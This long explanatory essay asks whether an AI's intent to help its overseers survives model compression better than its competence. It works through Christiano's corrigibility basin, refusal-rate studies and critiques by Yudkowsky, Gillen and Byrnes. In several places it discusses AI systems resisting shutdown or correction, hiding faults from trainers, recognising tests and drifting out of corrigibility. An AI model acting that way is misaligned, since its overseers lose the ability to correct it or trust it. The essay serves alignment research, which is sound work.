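# Whether an AI's intent to help survives compression better than its competence

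## The claim, its origin and how it could be measured

A large language model produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. Large models are expensive to run, so developers often make a smaller or cheaper version, a step called compression. This version is usually worse at something. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to build AI systems that try to do what people want, are particularly interested in what gets worse. If a model tries to help its overseers and is also good at its work, does its intent to help survive compression better than its skill?

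Some researchers expect an AI's intent to help to survive compression better than its competence, because they think trying to help is simple and tends to correct its own errors. Others expect small errors in an AI's values to be ruinous. Much of the experimental evidence comes from engineers who wanted cheaper models and weren't testing this claim, so its relevance depends largely on what exactly the claim is and what would count as evidence for it.

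### Ways to make a model smaller

Engineers have three main methods for compressing a model, and *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares them on the same models. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. A model with 16-bit weights may still work with 4-bit ones, which need about a quarter of the memory. Pruning deletes weights, either individually, where some rule marks them as unimportant, or in whole blocks such as layers. In distillation, developers train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers also combine these methods, often by pruning a model to about half its size and then training what remains with the original as the teacher.

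Quantization and pruning damage a finished network. Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network, and what the student learns depends on what the teacher's outputs show and on the student's capacity. An aim could survive quantization and pruning but not distillation, or the reverse.

### Intent and competence

Intent here means what a system is trying to do, and competence means how well it succeeds. The distinction follows Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who proposed in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers motive but not knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant goes to the shop for apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what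 the operator wants. Telling it about the oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

Christiano cautioned that if an assistant cannot recognise its operator or communicate with him, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. If a capable teacher is compressed into a small enough student, there may therefore be no intent left to measure. He also warned against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Natural selection optimized people for reproductive fitness, but people do not try to maximize it. Similarly, a student is trained to match its teacher's outputs, but that does not settle what it ends up trying to do.

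*ALBA*, a short post named after one version of Christiano's training scheme, objects to the split between intent and competence on the grounds that "aligned" has no clear meaning apart from capacity. A reward might match human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few odd ones people have thought of, but a far more capable agent will reach circumstances nobody thought of, where it is unclear what "still aligned" would mean. The objection is strongest when capacity increases. A compressed model is usually weaker than its teacher and mostly meets situations the teacher could handle, so its behavior can still be compared with the teacher's. Part of the objection still applies, though, because some of what looks like motive depends on skill. For example, a model that wants to avoid misleading people has to be able to notice when it is misleading them.

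The meaning of "alignment" also varies. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, a list of subjects for research funding, uses it for building systems that robustly advance human interests, which includes a good deal of competence. A report that compression damages "alignment" may therefore be about something much broader than intent.

### Amplification and distillation

The claim grew out of Christiano's plan for training very capable AI, which Ajeya Cotra summarised in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A person first trains a model to do a job, such as a personal assistant's, as she would do it herself. The model is no better than she is, but it is fast and she can run many copies. In the amplification step, she gives one copy the team's meeting schedule, another the client's budget and another the lunch order, and combines their answers, so the group decides better than she could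 alone. The group is slow and expensive to run, so in the distillation step a new, faster model learns to reproduce its decisions. Copies of the new model then work with her as a stronger group, which trains the next model, and the cycle repeats. Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Its network learned to predict the moves that a long search would choose, and the search then ran again with the improved network. Every round includes distillation, so anything lost in that step may accumulate over the rounds.

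The plan can tolerate some loss of competence in each distillation because amplification more than makes up for it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, written by Alex Zhu and endorsed by Christiano, describes the cycle as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation: the new model is weaker than the group that trained it but stronger than the single model it replaces. Amplification isn't designed to improve intent in the same way. Cotra requires only that it not spoil the aims of the models inside it. Suppose, for illustration, that each distillation kept 99 per cent of a model's aligned intent and that nothing restored the rest. After a hundred rounds, about 37 per cent would remain. Nobody knows how to measure intent this way, but the example shows why the plan needs intent to survive distillation better than competence does.

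Zhu addresses the same worry about small losses over a hundred rounds. He replies that imitation mostly gives the new model a starting point, and that most of the assurance comes from further training. In that training, the overseeing group rewards conduct it approves of, questions the model about its reasoning and searches for situations that would make it misbehave. Zhu also reports two of Christiano's intuitions about corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to help its overseers find and correct its mistakes, including mistakes in its own aims. The intuitions are that corrigibility has a simple core and that an agent with some of it wants more. If so, Zhu writes, corrigibility is "most likely to improve over distillation rather than worsen".

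That is probably the closest thing to an original statement of the claim, and it concerns distillation under close supervision. It does not imply that a model will keep its aims when an engineer rounds its weights to 4 bits with no overseer involved. Experiments on ordinary compression test a related claim, which would support Christiano's if it held but weaken it somewhat less if it failed. Zhu also reports that Christiano thinks corrigibility might be impossible to learn safely or might not be robust, in which case Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

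### Simplicity, robustness and attraction

"Survives better" combines several ideas that need separate evidence. Zhu, for example, uses "robust" to describe the tendency of a somewhat corrigible agent to become more corrigible. This report uses "attraction" for that tendency and "robustness" in its everyday sense of withstanding damage.

Simplicity is the claim that aligned intent has a short description. A student too small to copy its teacher fully must leave something out, and training pushes it to use its limited capacity where that reduces its errors most. Training should therefore favor a disposition that takes little capacity and shows in nearly every answer over the details of organic chemistry, which take a lot and rarely come up. So simplicity predicts that even quite small students will try to do what the teacher tried to do, and that the gap between intent and competence will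 widen as students shrink. The prediction assumes that the teacher's outputs show its aims, which solved algebra problems alone would barely do. If students learned much of a well-meaning teacher's knowledge but little of its aim from outputs that showed both, that would be strong evidence against simplicity.

An aim is robust if a model that already has it still acts on it after some of the model's weights are deleted and the others are rounded. When a student model is too small to copy its teacher accurately, the copying errors have a similar effect to this damage. If the aim is robust, the student should still pursue it, but less competently. A robust aim does not have to be simple, since a complicated aim that a network stores many times over could outlast a simple one that depends on a few weights.

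*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) argued that agents starting anywhere in a range of slightly wrong aims would move over time toward the same acceptable outcome, and called this range a "basin of attraction". On this view, the undersized student may well have slightly wrong aims after distillation, but it would then ask when unsure, accept correction, and in later rounds help to train successors whose aims are closer to the right ones. Someone who thinks human value is fragile would answer that the small error has already done too much harm.

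Attraction is much the hardest of these ideas to test with existing compression experiments. A frozen model's aims don't change, so a test run soon after compression can neither confirm nor refute attraction. An experimenter would have to start with a model whose aims are slightly wrong, let it learn or act under some process of correction, and see which way its aims shift. If a quantized model keeps behaving well, that is evidence for robustness but almost no evidence for or against attraction.

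### What "better" means

Even with the claim narrowed down, the verdict can depend on how the experimenter counts. Suppose a teacher model completes 80 per cent of its tasks and acts as a well-intentioned assistant would in 95 per cent of the cases that test its intent. After compression, the figures fall to 50 and 80 per cent.

| Way of counting | Competence (80% to 50%) | Intent (95% to 80%) | Larger loss |
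|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 30 | 15 | Competence |
| Share of the original score kept | 62.5% | 84% | Competence |
| Growth in failures | 2.5 times | 4 times | Intent |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.56 | Intent |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. At 50 per cent the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. If well-intended conduct drops from 95 per cent, where the odds are 19 to 1, to 80 per cent, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39.

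Which row of the table matters depends on the question. Percentage points suit a user who counts finished tasks. The growth in failures suits anyone who has to deal with the harm. A system that makes a million such choices a day would go from 50,000 bad ones to 200,000. Log-odds are the best fit if the question is whether the same compression reduced intent less than competence. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and when it chooses between two options, a given shift in the gap between their scores changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probabilities. However, log-odds are hard to measure when success rates are close to 100 per cent. A fall from 99.9 to 99 per cent lowers the log-odds by 2.3, more than either loss in the table, yet a test of a hundred prompts could not reliably distinguish those rates.

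Published studies use different scales. Von Rad and colleagues report each score as a percentage of the uncompressed model's score, which can make a badly damaged model look better than it is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scores 61.4 per cent before compression and 27.6 per cent after a severe form of pruning that removes two of every four weights. The pruned model therefore keeps 45 per cent of its original score. But each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent, and the model keeps only about 7 per cent of its original margin above guessing.

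*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much probability a model gives to a reference answer, in nats per token. (A token is a word or a piece of one. A loss of 0.69 nats means that the model gives each token, on average, about half the probability it gave before.) For distillation, it compares a trained student with the same student before training, whereas a study of survival would compare the student with its teacher. A student can therefore improve by the paper's measure and still fall far short of its teacher.

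Competence also consists of several abilities, which compression can affect differently. Cheng and colleagues compressed twelve public models and found that mathematics, code and question answering declined in no fixed order, with losses at the same setting that differed by up to a factor of a hundred. Von Rad and colleagues found a more consistent pattern, in which models kept more of their knowledge than of their multi-step reasoning. When they deleted half the weights of Llama 3.1 with the Wanda method, the model kept 84 per cent of its knowledge score and 40 per cent of its reasoning score. The two findings are compatible because the question answering that Cheng and colleagues tested requires several steps rather than plain recall. They are a problem for the claim as usually worded, because a measure of intent that kept 60 per cent of its value in the Llama experiment would have survived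 better than reasoning but worse than knowledge.

Averages can also hide changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization flips 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers between right and wrong even where overall accuracy falls by less than 2 per cent. If five answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and four go the other way, accuracy drops by one point although nine answers have changed. Similarly, a model may decline as many harmful requests as before but accept some that it used to decline, and those could be the most harmful.

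### Refusal as a stand-in for intent

Researchers can't measure a model's intent directly, so most experiments count refusals. Researchers give a model a list of harmful requests, record how many it refuses, then compress it and repeat the test. The method needs few resources and produces a number that they can compare with a mathematics score. Developers also deliberately train models to refuse, so researchers can test for a specific behaviour that compression might remove, and they can use a second model to mark the answers. Von Rad and colleagues, whose reliability tests cover safety, fairness, privacy and other areas, used automatic judges for 12 of their 30 datasets. On 200 answers that people had also marked, one judge agreed with the people 97 per cent of the time and the other 91 per cent.

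Their safety score combines refusal of misuse, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a refusal), and the ability to recognise that an alarming-sounding request is harmless. Without the last component, a model could earn a perfect score by declining everything. They found that a compressed model that keeps its performance has not necessarily kept its safety, so at the least, one cannot infer the safety score from the performance score.

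*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested the effect of compressing the text a model reads, without changing the model itself. Refusal rates dropped, which the paper described as an erosion of the model's alignment guardrails. Adding a refusal signal to the compressed text's internal representation restored the safe behaviour. This shows that the signal can trigger refusal, but it leaves open whether the model lost and regained any intent to protect people.

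Refusal rates can overstate how well intent survives compression, because a model can refuse from habit. If training taught it to decline any request containing the word "bomb", it will refuse historians as well as terrorists, and such a crude habit might survive compression intact. Refusal rates can also understate how well intent survives. Suppose a compressed model no longer knows that two household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and it recommends the mixture to someone who wants a stronger cleaning solution. The model is trying to help but lacks the knowledge, yet a count of refusals would record a loss of intent. Compression removes knowledge, so such errors are to be expected, and they bias the evidence against the claim that intent survives. Severe damage can bias the evidence in favor of the claim, because a model that can no longer write working malware may seem safe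 if the grader checks only for harmful content in the answer.

Whether refusal shows an intent to help also depends on whose wishes count. A model that writes malware for a user who asks for it is doing what that user wants. The refusal test therefore measures whether the model puts its developer's rules above the user's request, which is one part of aligned intent toward an overseer. It does not measure whether the model puts honest effort into ordinary work or would admit a mistake.

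Some researchers measure other behaviour, such as social bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that at 3 bits per weight models give biased answers on 6 to 21 per cent of the items where they had shown no bias before, a change that standard quality measures do not detect. The ambiguity remains, since a stereotyped answer may come from ill will, careless reading or a failure to notice that the question gives too little information. A sharper test would ask the compressed model whether carrying out each harmful request would hurt anyone, and then give it the request. A model that still recognises the harm but now helps anyway has lost something close to intent, while one that no longer recognises the harm has lost competence first.

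## The argument that trying to help is simple and self-correcting

Christiano made the case most fully in his essay *Corrigibility*. He uses "corrigible" more broadly than most writers, many of whom mean only that an AI doesn't resist being switched off. In his sense, a corrigible AI also helps its overseers correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them clarify what they want and leaves them in control of their resources. He argues that an AI needs only rough knowledge of its overseers to behave this way, and that a nearly corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible.

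### A rough model of the overseer

The argument starts with what Christiano calls an act-based agent, which chooses each action by what its overseer would want now, rather than working out the overseer's deepest values and pursuing them for decades. The overseer wants, among other things, to be able to switch the agent off, so the agent lets him. The agent needs no special mechanism to make it accept the off switch, and no evidence that it has made a mistake.

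AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system with a goal will protect that goal from change, because it would achieve less of its current goal if it were given a different one. Christiano thinks act-based agents are generally an exception, because they act on their overseer's wishes, including wishes about whether they protect their goals.

In one version of the design, the agent predicts how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" An agent that misjudges his politics or his taste in music can still predict that he would object to a lie, or to an agent that kept running after he pressed the button. The prediction is even easier when the agent is considering an action because it would deceive him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with introducing the concept of corrigibility, suggested that such judgements look easy only to humans.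 Christiano replied that it is objectively easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise the deceptive plan.

He contrasts this agent with one that has its own long-term aims, nearly the same as the overseer's, and accepts correction only because it serves those aims. A slight mismatch between their aims then makes the agent and the overseer adversaries. The thesis that human value is fragile is most worrying for this second kind of agent. An act-based agent can be just as wrong about what its overseer values and still stop when the overseer tells it to.

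If Christiano is right, aligned intent consists of a crude model of the overseer and a habit of consulting it, and both might fit into a small student model. He has also framed the ease of learning corrigibility as a question of how much bigger a model needs to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. Nobody has measured this, but if the difference is tiny, corrigibility would be more likely to survive compression.

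However, his confidence depends partly on agents becoming more capable. He expects smarter agents to misjudge their overseers less often, so if an agent can predict objections well enough today, its successors should be able to as well. Compression reduces capability, and a small enough student model could not predict what its overseer would object to.

### Why a nearly corrigible agent might improve

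An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own aims. If training gave it a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass on the distortion, and its successors may add more. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's aims, even where these differ from its own. It doesn't have to know where the differences lie, only that the overseer would like them to be smaller.

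Suppose a model is slightly too inclined to tidy up and deletes old drafts that its overseer would have kept. It then helps prepare training examples for the next model. If it valued tidiness for its own sake, it would fill the examples with tidy folders, but if it is corrigible, it will list the deletions for the overseer or ask about the ones it is unsure of. The overseer tells it to keep the drafts, and the next model starts closer to what the overseer wants.

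This is why Christiano expects a basin of attraction and doesn't think developers have to get an AI's aims exactly right. He compares the usual picture of alignment to walking on a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no lasting harm. He applies the same reasoning to amplification, where the combined system's effective aims may drift. The system will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. Overseers can then watch for distinct failures instead of worrying about every slight change.

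Christiano described the argument as "not at all formal". Some changes that look small in the space of all possible minds would still make an agent stop being corrigible, so developers have to design agents whose likely successors stay in the part of that space where small departures from corrigibility get corrected. The claim that objections are easy to predict mostly applies to situations like those in the agent's training. For other situations, he hoped to rely on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them. He also conceded that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of robustness, since it can fail in the same way.

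That concession matters here because pruning may delete the weights that make a model consult its overseer's wishes. Without those weights, the model would also lack what would lead it to correct the loss.

### Error over repeated rounds

A simple recursion shows how much depends on correction. Let *e* be the distance between what a model is trying to do and what its overseers want. In each round of training, some fraction *r* of the old error carries over and the round adds new error *n*:

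e(next) = r·e + n

Each round removes part of the error it inherits if *r* is below 1, and none of it if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is above 1, the inherited error grows, as it might when a model that cares too much about looking helpful hides its faults from the people training its successor. The table is for a model that starts with no error, with *n* set at 0.05.

| Round | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
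|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

With *r* at 0.8, the error levels off toward *n*/(1 − *r*) = 0.25. It never returns to zero because every round adds a little more, but for Christiano's argument it only has to stay inside the basin.

Suppose the basin ends at a distance of 1, where the model stops cooperating with correction. The model reaches that edge in round 20 if *r* is 1, and passes it in round 12 if *r* is 1.1. Even if *r* is 0.97, the error grows toward 1.67 and passes the edge in round 31. With this much new error per round, the model stays inside permanently only if *r* is below 0.95. The basin therefore has to be wide compared with the error each round adds, as well as sloping the right way.

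The recursion reduces errors of aim to a single number and treats *r* as constant. In practice, *r* probably rises with *e*, since a model that has drifted further will cooperate less with the people trying to correct it. A single severe compression could also add more than 1 to *e* at once, and then the slope of the basin wouldn't matter.

### A student that nobody inspects

Most compressed models go through only one round. A company trains a student on its teacher's answers, runs some benchmarks and releases the student. A student that imitates well will copy the teacher's errors of aim, so *r* is about 1, and the student's own copying mistakes make up *n*. For *r* to be lower, something has to remove the teacher's errors while keeping its good aims.

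In Christiano's plan, the overseeing group does this during further training. An ordinary developer could get some of the same effect by having the teacher flag its own doubtful answers and removing them from the training data. The student might also notice during deployment that it was doing something its overseers wouldn't like and report this, and the developer could use the reports in the next round of training. All of these methods need both an agent that notices errors and an overseer able to repair them, since the student's reports won't change its weights if nobody reads them.

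A small student might also drop some of its teacher's oddities because it lacks the capacity to store them. That would lower *r* without any overseer, but through simplicity rather than attraction. The same process could remove a scruple as easily as a vice if the scruple took more capacity to store.

Compression can also make the student worse at noticing its own mistakes. Noticing them often takes several steps of reasoning, and von Rad and colleagues found that pruned models lost more of their reasoning than of their knowledge. So compression may increase both *r* and *n*. Even if aligned intent survives a loss of skill at first, its recovery in later rounds depends on some of the skill that compression removed.

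Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, describes a mechanism that might work with no overseer present. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he rejects iterated distillation and amplification as a route to powerful AI but keeps Christiano's idea of an agent guided by approval. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he is unlikely to trick Hugh into giving it, because as soon as he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The real Hugh would be impressed once deceived, but Alex judges the plan by how he imagines Hugh reacting to it now.

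An AI that checked its plans against a learned image of its present overseer would have the same reason not to manipulate him, and a student could inherit that image along with everything else. Byrnes asks what happens when the image differs from the real person. He also doubts that the image could judge a plan that depends on science the real person has never heard of. A commenter added that no feedback loop would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes answered that he was offering a case study and had no plan for alignment. The central difficulty for a compressed student seems to me to be that an imagined overseer may keep its conduct decent for as long as the image is accurate, but can't repair damage to the image.

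### Whether deference suits a capable mind

Yudkowsky accepts part of Christiano's case. He thinks corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than the whole of human values, but that deference is unnatural for a mind, so training on human-labelled examples is very unlikely to find that core. In his view, almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from deference. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), a commentary on the AI company Anthropic's description of the character it wants its model Claude to have, gives the traditional reason for this: a rational agent should want to keep its current preferences, because a changed agent would no longer act on them.

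Yudkowsky imagines a human child brought up to feel great respect for a bizarre alien that eats babies, and to defer to it. He expects that the child would stop deferring as it grew more intelligent and thought through what its own values implied, no matter how strong its respect was. Others in the debate use the example of training a system to believe that 51 is prime. It would be hard to do this and also make the system good at arithmetic, because everything else it knows about numbers implies that 51 is 3 × 17.

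If deference resembles the false belief about 51, a model has to store it as an exception to its ordinary reasoning. That takes up capacity, so a small student should lose its deference early. Christiano expects the model to learn deference as part of how it reasons, from people who supervise the individual steps. In that case, a student should lose it late, along with reasoning in general. Neither man was writing about compression, but their views imply these different results.

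Yudkowsky also warned that an AI could seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same simple principle after becoming more intelligent. Christiano replied that this assumes the AI holds corrigibility as an explicit principle that it can examine. He was unsure of his own view, and gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that researchers could state in advance and that would matter to their analysis. The warning applies less to a single compression than to repeated amplification, which is meant to produce increasingly capable systems.

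### Corrigibility as the only goal

Some of the conflict Yudkowsky describes arises because developers want an AI both to do something useful and to accept correction. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't work on a cure once it is off. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, an approach he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). In an interview about the proposal, he argued that adding a second goal creates drives that work against corrigibility and makes the combination fragile. His AI would still work on cancer if its overseers asked it to. Critics reply that developers would have to train it to do such work, and that this training may conflict with the training for corrigibility.

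Harms regards corrigibility as a single simple idea that produces obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to be shut down. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a response to his series, points out that he spends much of the series listing the properties of a corrigible goal, but leaves open whether the list is complete and how to trade one property against another. It recommends reducing the concept to a bare minimum. This matters for small student models because learning the list item by item takes a lot of capacity, whereas learning a single underlying idea might take little. Compression could help settle which is true, because properties with a common source should weaken together, while those stored separately should fail at different points.

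Corrigibility also has minimal definitions. Nayebi (2026) lists conditions for an agent with a shutdown button: it shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent anyone from pressing it, and doesn't try to press it itself. A reference entry also titled *Corrigibility* similarly requires only that an agent not interfere with attempts to correct it, and treats active help as a stronger form. Conditions like these are easier to test than Christiano's broad notion, but an agent could meet them without wanting its overseers to find its errors. The overseers would then have to bring *r* below 1 without its help, so Christiano's attraction requires the stronger form.

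Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, objects to CAST on different grounds in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Yudkowsky's original idea was an AI that understands it may be flawed. Harms's AI lacks this understanding and defers to its overseer because it aims to empower him. When the AI and its overseer design the next version, the AI refrains from "fixing" that version to suit itself only because the overseer doesn't want it to. Gillen thinks this gives the AI a strong incentive to let the overseer make certain mistakes, which CAST tries to counter with a preference against manipulating him.

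### The many directions of drift

Byrnes has a more general doubt about the basin. A model has millions or billions of weights, and it can change in as many directions. For corrigibility to be stable, something has to pull the model back when it drifts in any of these directions. Suppose that each direction had a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance that a thousand directions were all safe would be 37 per cent, and for a million it would be practically zero.

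The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the directions are independent. A valley floor needs higher ground in infinitely many compass directions, yet valleys are common because the same geological process shaped all the slopes. One reply to Byrnes used this comparison and added that a model is likely to change in relatively few directions, since most possible changes would make it worse at everything and training avoids them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a corrigible AI that understands what it is doing won't choose a change that makes it less corrigible, and that this single reason could cover all the directions.

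Byrnes answered that every new insight changes the model, and that nobody can foresee an insight's effect before having it. He agreed that training would keep a model corrigible if developers could reliably measure corrigibility and train on the measurements. They can't, so the model has to monitor itself, and drift can impair the monitoring too. In his example, an AI learns how deeply its supervisor cares about her best friend and gradually comes to care about the friend itself. It then decides to help the supervisor with everything unless she someday tries to hurt the friend. With this seemingly harmless exception, the AI has stopped being corrigible. Shah replied that any goal can drift in this way. Byrnes agreed, but said that the basin was supposed to solve that problem.

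Shah's reply helps less with compression than with an AI that edits itself. The model doesn't choose how an engineer rounds its weights, so it can't use good judgement to steer the change. The reply about few directions is also weaker, because it concerns changes made by training, and quantization alters nearly every weight. The model's aims may still be robust enough that most of these alterations hardly affect them.

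Another participant in the exchange distinguished two claims that the word "basin" tends to conflate. The first is that a fully corrigible AI will stay corrigible because it notices and corrects its own drift. The second is that a partly corrigible AI will help its overseers make it fully corrigible. The participant found the second less plausible, because there may be many states close to true corrigibility in which a model gets stuck, with a plausible but incomplete notion of what its overseers want and no sign that anything needs repair. A damaged student would be in this position, since it may have kept most of what made its teacher corrigible but lost the ability to notice that something is missing.

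### Faults that tests do not reveal

Gillen expects that even a diligent overseer working with a willing AI will run out of visible flaws to correct while others remain. He compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders soon fix the leaks and drag they find, and the ship passes every test. But it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and they can't test that on the lake. Competent builders succeed by working out in theory how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthening the ship accordingly. Builders who only fixed what went wrong on the lake would lose the ship.

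In this comparison, the storm stands for the state of an AI that has helped to run ten large research projects, has redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and has thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen lists human examples of faults that might appear only then. A person may have a desire he never notices until he can satisfy it. He may behave well out of habits that he drops once he examines them. He may defer to an imagined mentor only while he believes the mentor knows more than he does. Developers can't easily test for faults like these. When they do find a fault, they usually train on examples of the bad behaviour. The behaviour goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

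The recursion can represent this if the error has a visible part and a hidden part. Suppose that in each round, correction removes 20 per cent of the existing visible error but none of the hidden error, and new error then adds 0.04 to the visible part and 0.01 to the hidden part. The visible error levels off at 0.2, so the process looks to the overseers as if it has converged. The hidden error keeps growing, and after about eighty rounds the total reaches the edge of the basin at 1.

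Defenders of ordinary alignment research answer that every fault they catch improves the odds, and that better tools for looking inside models will expose some faults that behaviour doesn't reveal. Gillen agrees, but thinks the benefit levels off quickly. Another suggestion is that developers should go through the dangerous changes slowly and keep testing, but he replies that an AI more capable than its testers could recognise the tests. He also doesn't expect the AI's honest help to make much difference, because the AI would be guessing about its own future faults much as the researchers are. He concludes that the approach is nearly certain to fail, although he admits that his method of imagining hidden faults could lead him to overestimate the danger.

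His conclusion is less worrying for a single compression than for the long development he has in mind, because engineers can compare the student with its teacher on any input they like. It is as if the ship builders had an earlier ship that had already crossed the ocean. But the comparison covers only the inputs engineers think to try, and it can't reveal a fault that the student shares with its teacher.

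### Whether the overseers' own values improve

So far, error has meant departure from what the overseers want. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI alignment, asks whether they want the right things. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), he points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together also form an agent, whose aims may be a distorted version of the overseer's true values. The overseer may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, avoid arguments against his moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with him. He may also be too careless with new and dangerous choices that AI makes possible, such as modifying his own mind.

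A corrigible AI will help its overseer get what he wants. For the result to be good in the long run, the overseer's values must also have a basin of attraction, so that he corrects his mistakes over time. But if human values have a broad basin, an AI that learned them directly and slightly wrongly might also converge on the right ones, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over learning values directly. If they don't, a corrigible AI may help its overseer toward a bad outcome.

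One reply to Dai's question was that the basin is probably thick in some directions and thin in others. A system that tried to work out values as careful people do, checking its reasoning for mistakes by its current best standards, might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them, so its *r* would be low enough. Another commenter thought that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong answer, since the overseers can change their minds. Dai doubted this, because people who don't want to hear objections may never change their minds. He also noted how few people were studying the problem.

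Dai's question affects how valuable it is for aligned intent to survive compression, but not whether it survives. A student that kept its teacher's intent perfectly would serve mistaken overseers as willingly as the teacher did.

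## The argument that a small error in values can cost everything

In Christiano's argument, a student can be wrong about its overseer's values as long as it still defers to the overseer. Other researchers worry about a student that acts on its own copy of those values. Compression is likely to make the copy imperfect, and Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future shaped by an imperfect copy of human values could contain almost nothing of worth.

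### Complexity and fragility

The worry combines the claim that human values are complex, meaning no short description captures everything people care about, with the claim that they are fragile, meaning that losing one part can ruin the whole.

Values could be complex without being fragile, or the reverse. Someone with a thousand mild preferences about food has complex tastes, but a cook who forgets one of them will still make a good dinner. A phone number is simple but fragile, because dialing one wrong digit reaches a stranger. If values are complex, a small student model will probably lose some of its teacher's, and how much that loss matters depends on whether values are also fragile.

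Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. An AI that values everything people value except variety might find the best possible moment and repeat it for as long as the universe lasts. Each repetition would be wonderful, but most people would think the future as a whole a waste. In his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he listed sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He claimed only that more than one part of human value is this critical, not that every part is.

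Boredom is also complicated. People don't want to tire of breathing, but they do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game, and slightly recolouring the pixels shouldn't make the level count as new. A student could therefore inherit a kind of boredom and still lose what matters about it. If it learned that any visible difference counts as novelty, it might fill the future with copies of one moment in slightly different colours.

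Some readers replied that an AI wouldn't need to inherit boredom, because an agent that wants to do science or find gold has to explore and so will avoid getting stuck on one activity. Yudkowsky expects most such agents to explore only until further search is no longer worthwhile, and then to repeat the best option they have found.

### Five goods and one budget

As a toy example, suppose people value five goods and have a budget of 5 to spend on them, and the value of the result is the product of the five amounts. The best plan is to spend 1 on each good, for a value of 1. A student learns these values from its teacher but gets the weight of four goods wrong by 10 per cent, so it spends 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The product is 0.98, a loss of 2 per cent. Another student omits one good. It spends 1.25 on each of the other four and nothing on the fifth, so the product is 0.

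Forgetting a good is the extreme case of giving it too little weight. If the student's weights are wrong by 30 per cent instead of 10, the value falls to 0.83. It falls to 0.56 at 50 per cent and to 0 at 100 per cent, where two goods get nothing.

Every good is essential when value is the product of the five amounts. Suppose instead that value is the sum of their square roots. Each good still matters less the more of it there is, but people can do without any one of them. The best plan is again to spend 1 on each, for a total of 5. The student that leaves out a good now achieves 4 × √1.25, or about 4.47, a loss of 11 per cent.

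In all these cases the student spends the whole budget. A weaker student might control only part of it, while people spend the rest equally on the five goods. The table shows how much value is lost when the student has forgotten one good.

| Student's share of the budget | Loss if value is the product | Loss if value is the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% |
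| 90% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% |

A student with a tenth of the budget does little harm because people still spend 0.9 on the good it no longer values. At small shares, the loss grows roughly with the square of the share. This is reassuring for a single compressed model but less so for amplification, because an error that causes a 0.7 per cent loss in one round could cause a nearly total loss if a later, more powerful system inherits it along with control of the whole budget.

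### Errors that appear only at extremes

The student that lost 2 per cent had slightly wrong weights but the right kind of objective, one that values a good more as it becomes scarcer. A student could fail to learn this without anyone noticing if the teacher's examples all came from nearly even budgets. When the five amounts are all close to 1, their product almost equals their sum minus 4. For amounts of 1.05, 1.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 1, the product is 0.995 and the sum minus 4 is 1. A student that learned the sum instead of the product could therefore match the examples almost perfectly.

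But a student that maximizes a sum gains nothing by dividing its budget evenly. If it overrates one good by even a thousandth, it will put the entire budget into that good, and the product will be 0.

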